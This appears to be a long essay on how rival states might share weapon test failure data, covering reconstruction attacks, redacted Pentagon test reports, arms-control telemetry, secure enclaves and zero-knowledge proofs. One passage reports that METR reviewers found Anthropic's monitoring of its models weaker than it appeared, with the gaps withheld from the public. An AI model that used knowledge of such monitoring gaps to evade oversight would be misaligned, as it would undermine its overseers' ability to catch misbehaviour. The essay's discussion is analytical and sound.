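In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved a much more general result about a database with one secret entry per row, either 0 or 1. In a test record, 1 could stand for a failed trial. A curator keeps the rows secret but answers questions of the form "how many of these rows contain a 1?", deliberately making each answer slightly wrong.

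Their simplest argument assumes that no answer is wrong by more than E. An attacker asks for the number of 1s in each possible group of rows, then looks for any list of 0s and 1s whose counts are all within E of the answers. At least one such list exists, because the true one fits. Some rows may have a 1 in the attacker's list when the truth is 0. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and its true count was 0, so the answer was at most E. The attacker's own count for the group is within E of that answer, so the list has at most 2E wrong 1s. The same reasoning limits the wrong 0s to 2E, so at most 4E rows are wrong in total. With 1,000 trials and answers that are off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 trials right.

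A table of 1,000 rows has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groups of rows, too many for anyone to ask about. Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version. An attacker who asks about a manageable number of random groups can rebuild nearly all the rows with ordinary computing, as long as the errors in the answers are well below the square root of the number of rows, which is about 32 for 1,000 trials. To prevent this, a curator who answers many questions has to make its answers at least that inaccurate.

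Readers of an annual report can't choose the questions, and they seldom know which trials went into each total. The theorem better describes what could go wrong in a bilateral exchange. If each side may ask the other's testers follow-up questions, such as whether a figure was different in winter, every accurate answer gives the asker another equation for working out the results of individual trials.

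### What added noise would cost

Dinur and Nissim's result led to differential privacy, now the standard way of deciding how much random noise to add to published statistics. It suits a census or a medical database because it can hide facts about individuals while preserving facts about the whole group. Noise large enough to hide one patient's data barely changes the share of all patients who recovered.

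The sensitive information about a weapon is itself a statistic, such as how often a drone fails in low sun. An enemy and the officer who has to rely on the drone both want that figure, so noise added to the data to hide it from the enemy also hides it from the officer.

The two reports on the coastal drone show how much accuracy is lost when noise is added to protect failure data. An attacker can estimate the gap between the low-sun rate and the ordinary rate by subtracting one published figure from the other and dividing by 0.09. This calculation magnifies random errors in the two figures about sixteenfold, which helps the owner hide the gap. Even so, to make the real gap of 79 points hard to tell from no gap at all, the owner would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points to each figure. The true 1.79% could then be published as anything from 0 to nearly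 7%, and the true 8.9% as anything from 4% to 14%. A commander choosing between a recogniser that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 4% of the time could not rely on such figures.

Repeated releases weaken the protection that added noise gives. If the owner draws fresh noise for every release, a reader can average the releases, and 25 pairs of reports would cut the error to a fifth. To prevent this, the owner has to add the noise once and reprint the same figure, or limit how many figures it ever releases.

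Reporting failure rates in broad bands reveals less. If the owner reports "under 5%" for the first set of tests and "5% to 10%" for the second, the gap between the two conditions could be anywhere from almost zero to 10 percentage points, yet a recipient can still tell a fairly reliable weapon from a very unreliable one. But the recipient can't tell a 1% failure rate from a 4% one, and a figure that moves into the next band after a known set of tests still reveals something about the results. Unless the owner uses cryptographic proofs, which could confirm a claim about test data without revealing the data, it has to accept some loss of precision and secrecy.

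### Harmless items that become secret together

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows American officials to classify information about vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must also expect that disclosure would cause damage and be able to describe that damage. A full failure finding about a weapon in service would usually meet both tests.

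The order also allows classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that would itself justify secrecy and that no single item reveals. For example, the drone's two failure rates and two test timetables each reveal little alone, but together they reveal something an enemy could use.

Compilation rules bind people who handle government documents. They can stop an official from putting the four facts in one public table, or keep an internal database of test results secret even if every entry is harmless on its own. They can't stop a stranger from doing the algebra once all four facts are public. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. That is awkward for weapon tests, because a record of failure is nearly always embarrassing as well as useful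 to an enemy.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a broader category that ranks below classified material. Law or policy restricts who may see it, although it is not legally secret. The Pentagon has used CUI to withhold test results from the public, and its largest dispute over sanitised failure data began with that category.

### The edited edition of 2022

DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, must send Congress a report on its work every year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon removed these reports from its website, though the public could still request printed copies, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, summed up the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back because the law already allowed a classified version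 for anything too sensitive. The Pentagon eventually restored them, and the office's website came to list every report from 2000 onwards.

In December 2021, the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next report would come in two editions, one for the public and a CUI edition for Congress and the Pentagon. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), he explained that some test details "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The armed services, not his office, would decide which details to withhold. He admitted that the public edition might therefore include a type of information for one program but not for another.

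The public edition of the Pentagon's report appeared in January 2022 with information missing for 22 programs. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* (2022) compared it with earlier years. Some of the cuts made sense as protection against an enemy. The section on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* still described trouble with the gear that launches and stops aircraft, which is of little use to an attacker. Only the controlled unclassified information (CUI) edition covered how well the ship's combat system detects and defeats incoming threats, which would help an attacker a great deal.

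Other cuts are harder to defend. Earlier reports had examined faults in the gearbox and rotors of the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter with more than 100 technical flaws to fix, but the new public edition only described the aircraft and listed test events. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained that the public edition omitted even a basic description of the F-35 fighter, which the two previous reports they checked had included. They also complained that it left out details of an engine shortage that officials had discussed in public testimony. Senator Elizabeth Warren predicted that the services would use the restriction to avoid disclosing failures. If the people responsible for a weapon decide what is sensitive, they will probably label much of the bad news about it sensitive.

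For each program, the edited report also noted what kind of information had moved to the CUI edition. A reader could learn, for instance, that the office had preliminary data on how vulnerable the CMV-22B transport aircraft was to enemy fire. This is the weakest of the five kinds of disclosure, a hint that there is something to find. A report that left out the same categories for every program would have revealed less.

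Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the office must accompany any classified or controlled report it sends to Congress with a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. The next report, in January 2023, came as a single public edition. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) reports that the restored detail included complaints from soldiers testing the Army's IVAS combat goggles, who said the goggles worked poorly in low light and made it hard to tell friend from foe. These details identify the system, the type of condition and the error, but not the error rate. By then the Army and Microsoft, which made the goggles, had agreed on further versions meant to fix the problems.

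Redaction can also leave weaknesses visible. In 2024 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted test report on the F-35 under freedom-of-information law. The report still described guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about defence against cyberattack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024).

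### The withdrawal of July 2026

The office sent its report for 2025 to Congress on 13 March 2026, according to DOT&E (2026). The report was frank about problems with an F-35 upgrade called TR-3. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026), published while F-35s were in combat, reported that the upgrade had been "predominately unusable" for most of the year. An Iranian reader could infer that the newest software was not ready, but could not learn how to shoot down an F-35.

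In July the Pentagon refused to let GAO publish its annual F-35 report, saying the whole document was CUI. A GAO official said this had not happened in two decades of such reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). On 30 July DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its own annual reports. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Bloomberg's reporting. To read them, people now needed a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card, which requires an FBI background check.

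The Pentagon's explanation was a version of the compilation argument. Adversaries could use AI and other tools to assemble scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to the statement quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The fear is reasonable in principle. Each annual report covers many weapons, and the facts needed to work out a missing detail may be in a budget document, a contract notice or a local newspaper. An analyst once needed months to read all this material, and a language model can now do it in an afternoon. An adversary could also subtract one year's figures from another's, since the series follows the same aircraft and ships year after year.

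It is much less clear that removing the links helped. The files stayed on the same website, and POGO found that anyone with the right address or a search engine could still open many of them on 17 August. POGO then published its own collection. Any foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons had already had years to download the reports, so the removal mostly inconvenienced journalists, congressional staff and taxpayers. The compilation argument supports editing future reports more than it supports hiding old ones. A defence official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public.

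### The law and the critics

POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws, one on the office's annual report and another that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. The second law is less strict than critics suggest. The U.S. Code exempts reports containing information that the Secretary of Defense decides to withhold "in the interest of national security", and the requirement applies only to reports submitted after 26 December 2013, which excludes about half of those that DOT&E removed. But the law gives the decision to withhold to the secretary, and the public accounts mention only an order by Henninger, not a decision by Pete Hegseth.

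The law on the annual report has no such exception. It concerns what Congress receives, and the old reports complied when the office submitted them without restrictions. The next report is due by 31 January 2027. If Henninger sends Congress a controlled version, she must also send an uncontrolled one, which members could presumably publish themselves.

Critics mainly charge that AI was an excuse to weaken oversight, and they point to earlier cuts at the Pentagon's testing office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that he said would save more than $300 million a year. It reduced the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30 and ended the support of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Some staff lost access to that data for about two months, according to a letter from Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross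 that draws on a GAO audit (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 by GAO's count, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's.

The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's warning that weapons could now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". If a fault is never documented, there is no record of it to leak, but nobody can warn the soldiers who depend on the weapon.

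A state has reason to hide the faults of even a good weapon, so Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, was wrong to tell Responsible Statecraft that the need to hide the reports proved the weapons were "garbage". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense made a more careful point in an interview quoted by Defense News, that Congress will have less information when it decides how to buy expensive and unproven systems such as Golden Dome, the planned missile defence shield. The evidence doesn't settle anyone's motives. Fear of AI can't explain the staff cuts, which came more than a year before the removal and which the Pentagon justified by cost and efficiency. If the Pentagon had sincerely feared compilation, one would also expect it to have taken down the files, not only the links.

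Henninger had promised at her confirmation hearing to keep the public as fully informed as possible, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*, another Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. It appears that by early December no one had replied publicly or restored the links.

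On 5 October, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that would use AI to automate classification, according to Lawrence (2026), *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the department's single reference for classification decisions. In his memo, Feinberg complained of outdated procedures, wrong classifications and data stuck in separate offices. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Lawrence that over-classification is a real problem, but that releasing information faster could speed up the "aggregate" effect, in which an adversary infers a secret from many small disclosures.

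Such a system might be more useful for checking reports before the Pentagon publishes them. A model could try to combine each draft with everything already public, and the Pentagon could then cut only the figures that would let a reader calculate withheld results. That would remove far less than hiding 25 years of reports. Nothing in Lawrence's account suggests that anyone has planned this.

### A weakness with no name

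On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in nearly the opposite way. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithm and described no method, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027.

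That is close to a bare statement that a weakness exists, but other public statements added detail. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

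An outsider could narrow down the weakness further from the recommended fix. The post-quantum standards replace the algorithms that set up secure connections and sign messages, but not the ciphers that then encrypt the traffic. Advice to hurry the switch therefore suggests a weakness in the algorithms being replaced, though the Financial Times report makes the best-known of them a less likely candidate. Neither company has confirmed this inference, and "did not break" does not rule out a weakness that falls short of a break. Bitcoin depends on digital signatures, and its price fell sharply, perhaps because traders reasoned similarly.

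A rival learns more from a bare statement of this kind about a cipher than about a weapon. Suppose a spy agency could search for a flaw in a widely used algorithm for $10 million, and a working attack would be worth $100 million to it. If it thinks the search has a 5% chance of success, the expected return is $5 million and it won't bother. If the announcement raises its estimate to 30%, the expected return is $30 million and the search is worth making. The agency can download the algorithm and start the same day. It also knows that two companies' models separately found flaws, though perhaps different ones, which suggests that a third searcher might succeed too. By contrast, every army already assumes that a rival's target recogniser has blind spots, so it learns almost nothing from an admission that one exists, and it has no copy to search.

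The two companies could be vague because one remedy works whichever algorithm is weak, so website owners can act on the warning without knowing what is wrong. Armed forces could sometimes do the same. A navy that had found the low-sun fault could advise its rival never to let a drone fire on a vessel that only its camera has identified. The advice would prevent the shooting of fishing boats on both sides without revealing that the fault involved the sun. But it would closely resemble the advice in any competent manual, and if the navy's own drone later fired at sunset, it would do little to persuade the rival that the shot was an accident.

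## Can rivals share a test result without the data behind it?

Vague advice does little to persuade a rival, partly because the rival cannot check it. The rival could check raw test records, but those show where the weapon fails. A state might instead share a result that its rival can verify without seeing the records. Sharing is worthwhile only if the rival believes the result and learns something that prevents accidents without learning how to defeat the weapon. The United States and Russia spent years working out such a bargain for nuclear missiles.

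### Tapes of missile flights

The telemetry from a ballistic missile test includes readings such as acceleration and engine pressure. START I, the arms reduction treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1991, required each side to give the other tapes of these signals. The tapes were useless without knowing which number was the acceleration, so the launching side also had to explain the format. The treaty's telemetry protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed 65 days after each flight test to do so. START I limited how much weight missiles could lift and how many warheads each type could carry, and flight data helped the other side check both.

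The sender did not have to explain signals from re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Some encryption also remained, since the U.S. State Department's *Telemetry Protocol* (2002) does not require the sender to describe how encrypted parts of a tape are coded.

New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less than START. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls its verification rules less costly and complex than START's. New START did not limit missiles' lifting power, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance, and they kept the exchange mainly as a gesture of openness. The treaty's telemetry annex excluded data from re-entry vehicles and let each side encrypt telemetry from launches it did not offer to share. The two countries had to agree each year on how many launches to share, and the Bilateral Consultative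 Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number at one each for 2011.

Both sides accepted the exchange because it was equal and because it left out data on how re-entry vehicles fly. A missile defence has to find and hit those vehicles, and the data would help it tell warheads from decoys. Data from the part of the flight when the engines were burning was fairly harmless, because neither side could attack a long-range missile then. Each had also long recorded the other's broadcasts, so the treaties mostly just removed the encryption. A failure finding is harder to divide in this way, because knowing the condition it describes is useful for both safety and attack.

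The launching side also chose which data to share. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, complained that with one exchange a year Moscow would probably hand over data on its ageing missiles and withhold data on its new ones. The annex limited this choice a little by requiring a state to announce before a launch that it might share the data, and then to leave the signal unencrypted. The rival could therefore record the flight even if the state later shared data from a different one.

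The annex contains one duty to explain failures. If the same part of the tape-playing equipment broke down twice, the supplier had to analyse the likely cause and recommend how to prevent it. The annex set no similar duty for the missiles.

Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. According to Inside Defense, the State Department then said Russia had refused to meet to agree on launches, and the United States would not share telemetry unilaterally. The treaty expired in February 2026.

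### The speed of an interceptor

In 2011 the Obama administration caused a fight in Congress by considering whether to give Moscow a single figure about the SM-3, an interceptor that the United States planned to station in and around Europe against Iranian missiles. Russia feared that the SM-3 could also intercept Russian missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, Moscow wanted a legal guarantee and data, including when an interceptor reached a certain speed.

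The disputed figure was burnout velocity, the speed of the interceptor when its motor runs out of fuel. It largely determines how far the interceptor can get in the time available, and therefore which missiles it can reach. The Washington Times (2011) reported in November that Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official, had discussed sharing the figure with the Russians. In December, while several senators were holding up Michael McFaul's nomination as ambassador to Moscow, The Washington Times (2011) reported that he had told senators that sharing it was possible. Senator Mark Kirk argued in Breaking Defense (2011) that Russia would pass the information straight to Iran, which could use it to counter the shield. The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval* (2012) reported that the Pentagon had still not decided by the following March whether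 to share it.

FAS's *Public Interest Report* (2011) had already published a rough speed for the version in service, a reported 3.0 to 3.5 kilometres a second. Ignoring gravity and the time spent accelerating, an interceptor at the top of that range would travel 17% further in the same time than one at the bottom, and cover 36% more area. An exact number would have made an Iranian planner's map more precise, but probably would not have changed it greatly.

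The number could reassure Russia only by showing which missiles the interceptor could not catch. If Russia could use it to calculate that its own missiles would outrun the SM-3, Iran could use it to calculate which of its present or future missiles would do the same.

In October 2011 the Missile Defense Agency also offered to let Russia bring its own radars to a test and measure the interceptor's speed and altitude, though Russia would get no classified performance data, according to The Moscow Times (2011). Tauscher insisted that the shield would only "chase the tail" of a Russian missile, and thought Russians might have to see this for themselves. They would have found their own measurements far easier to believe. But a good radar would have given them much the same figure that senators wanted to withhold, at least for that flight.

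Russia turned down an invitation to observe a U.S. missile test. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov wanted more than one chance to observe the system, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Won't Accept Invitation to Observe U.S. Missile Test* (2012).

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Armed Forces*, now forbids the Defense Department to spend money on giving Russia interceptor telemetry or information about burnout velocity, and Congress extended the ban to China in December 2024. The law makes an exception for early warning of ballistic missiles, which helps prevent an accidental war and reveals little about how to beat an interceptor.

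### A test inside a sealed machine

A missile has to fly to be tested, and anyone with a radar can watch. Software can run inside a locked box. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and closed to everyone, including the person who owns the computer. Two armies could use one to test a recogniser in four steps:

1. They agree on a scoring program, and both read its code.
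2. The enclave loads the program and issues an attestation, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the code, so that each side can check that nobody has altered it.
3. The owner sends in its recogniser, and the rival sends in test images that the owner has never seen. Both are encrypted until they reach the enclave.
4. The program counts the errors, releases a score and erases everything else.

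The rival can reasonably believe the score, since the owner could not train its recogniser on hidden images. But both sides have to trust the chip. The Open Skies Treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues describe it, dealt with a similar problem over surveillance flights. The observed country could either inspect the foreign aircraft beforehand, to check that it carried only the agreed sensors at the agreed resolutions, or supply an aircraft of its own. That arrangement worked for years, until the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

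A camera is easier to inspect than a processor. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could steal the keys that leading secure enclaves use to sign their attestations. Whoever has the machine in their own building could therefore fake a score or read the recogniser. If the enemy read it, the owner would be as exposed as if the weapon had been captured. The armies could put the machine in a neutral country under joint guard and destroy it after the test, which would be cumbersome but not unreasonable for a yearly exchange.

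Even a perfect enclave leaks information if the rival chooses the images. In the earlier example, one of 200 candidate countermeasures works. The rival can submit images showing 100 of them, and whether the score drops shows which half contains the one that works. By halving the list each time, the rival finds it in eight runs, compared with about 100 attempts on a battlefield.

Even if the program released only a pass or a fail, with 5% errors as the limit, the rival could find a working countermeasure by testing the candidates ten at a time. If the recogniser fails on 80% of the images with the working countermeasure and 1% of the rest, the group that contains it produces 8.9% errors and fails. The rival would need at most 23 runs to find it. The owner therefore has to limit the number of runs and have a say in the mix of images. It could, for instance, require every test set to cover all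 the agreed conditions in fixed proportions. But the score would then be an average, which would not reveal the low-sun fault to a rival that only wants to keep its fishing boats safe.

### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted chip. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The easiest example to picture is a physical one that Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed for nuclear disarmament in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

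Inspectors want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them see the design. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a grid of detectors. Thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would reveal the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector in advance with the count needed to bring every detector to about the same total behind a real warhead. With invented numbers, a detector behind a thick part might start at 700 and receive 300 neutrons, while one behind a thin part might start at 200 and receive 800. Both end near 1,000, and the inspectors see a flat grid. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through the thick part gives 1,200 there.

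The owner could try to cheat by loading a grid to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors first pick a reference warhead from a missile in service, then randomly choose which of two supposedly identical grids goes behind it and which goes behind the object being inspected. A grid made for a fake has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, which would reveal the cheating. Over five rounds, the chance of cheating undetected falls to about 3%.

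For software, the owner publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, then proves mathematically that the model with this fingerprint gave a particular answer to a particular input. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype built for customers who want to know which model is answering them, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The prototype covers Llama 4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

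Proving has become much faster. Proving 1,000 tokens from that model previously took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, though the earlier hardware may have been different. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, proving uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model, a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

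By those numbers, proving the result of a weapon test is feasible. If proving a recogniser's answer to one image took as long as proving a 1,024-token reply, one chip could prove a test of 10,000 images in about 26 hours, and the rival could check it in two days. The real times should be shorter because target recognisers are much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. However, FlashProve handles language models, so somebody would have to build the equivalent for vision.

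Two gaps matter more than cost. In the use Anthropic describes, customers know their question and the reply, and only the parameters stay hidden. An army would also want to hide the images and the individual answers and release only the total, which takes a further layer of proof. The second gap is that FlashProve's developers do not promise that their paper, their machine-checked mathematics and the running code describe exactly the same system, and a hostile intelligence service would look for the differences.

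A proof also depends on the choice of tests. The owner of the coastal drone could leave every low-sun image out of its test set and truthfully prove that the drone fails in 1% of trials. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a catalogue of conditions, have the owner publish the model's fingerprint, and only then draw the test images at random. The order matters, as in the warhead scheme, because an owner who knows the draw in advance can prepare for it. But a navy that knows about the low-sun fault has reason to argue for leaving low sun out of the catalogue.

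### A sealed finding

The same mathematics allows a simpler method, which may be more useful after an accident than any score. The owner writes down the full low-sun finding, adds some random characters, computes a fingerprint of the document, and gives the rival only the fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text, and the random characters stop the rival from trying likely findings until one matches. If a drone later fires on a fishing boat at sunset, the owner hands over the document, and the rival can use the fingerprint to confirm that it existed before the shooting.

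In the earlier example, disclosing the fault in advance raised a government's estimate of the chance that a shooting was an accident from 20% to 71%. A sealed finding could have the same effect without revealing anything to an enemy until it is opened in a crisis. The enemy would then learn of the weakness while it is still unrepaired.

A state could also cheat by sealing many findings and opening whichever one suited it. If it had sealed 20, each fitting a different twentieth of possible attacks, any shooting would fit one of them, and the estimate would go back to 20%. The two sides would have to limit the number of sealed findings, or let someone read them all and vouch that they came from real tests.

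### A reviewer who sees everything

A third party who vouches for a result would need access to the owner's secrets and the trust of people without that access. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, has been trying out this role at AI companies. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks its models posed and kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment on the private version alone. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

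After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, came to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic withheld the examples because it did not want particular gaps in its monitoring to end up in search results or in the training data of later models, a concern any weapons tester would recognise. The public now knows that the monitoring is weaker than it looks, without knowing how to get round it. This knowledge is closer than any average to what a rival needs for safety, but it also tells an attacker which part of the defences to try first.

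Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. From mid-October that year, six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

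Greater access led to more redaction in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. Readers therefore have to take the most important step of the argument on trust.

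METR does not always agree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider has more reason to believe reassurance from a reviewer that also publishes unwelcome judgements.

Unlike a proof, a human reviewer can ask whether the tests were the right ones, but armies would struggle to find one. METR and Anthropic are in the same country, under the same courts, and Anthropic would lose some of its lead if findings leaked. A reviewer who has read a weapon's failure findings will remember them, so the Pentagon would be least willing to admit a Chinese expert whom Beijing would trust. Experts from a neutral country might be acceptable if both sides believed that neither intelligence service would compromise them.

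A better arrangement might limit what each party learns. A mixed team could agree on the catalogue of test conditions without seeing any results, and an enclave or a proof could then produce the score without any person seeing the individual failures. The team would know what the owner had tested and the rival would know that the score was genuine, but only the owner would know where its weapon had failed.

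### What a flawed weapon can prove

Even then, the two sides have to decide what information the score should include. Suppose the team agrees on 20 conditions, including low sun, and the coastal drone's owner can prove any true statement about the results.

| Statement | What it offers a rival worried about accidents | What it offers an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in under 2% of all trials | Little, since one condition could still be deadly | Almost nothing |
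| Fails in under 5% of trials in each of the 20 conditions | A good deal, since none of the 20 is a trap | Almost nothing |
| Fails in under 5% of trials in 19 of the 20 conditions | A warning without a location | A list of 20 to search |
| Fails in 80% of trials in low sun | Exactly when to keep its boats away | Exactly when to attack |

A rival can check the statement that a drone passed in all 20 conditions and be reassured, while an attacker learns only that its obvious tricks will probably fail. But the statement is false for the drone with the low-sun fault, so its owner can't prove it. Verified results are therefore a good way to share successes, but most reasons for rivals to exchange results concern failures.

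Withholding a proof would also reveal information. If navies began to publish such proofs, a rival would assume that a drone without one had failed in at least one condition, and would know from the catalogue which 20 to try. It would draw the same conclusion if a navy proved the statement every spring and then skipped a year, especially if the navy had just changed the camera. A navy that wants to avoid this has to withhold proofs for its good weapons too.

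A state can share a bad test result in full once it has fixed the fault. After retraining its recogniser, the navy could give its rival the whole low-sun finding, including the suspected cause, and prove that the new version fails in under 5% of low-sun trials. The rival could look for the same fault in its own recognisers and would have good reason to believe in the repair, but it could not verify which version the drones at sea were carrying. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on a few drones picked at random, as they would with warheads. But software is much quicker to change than a warhead, and the navy could reload the old version as soon as the inspectors left.
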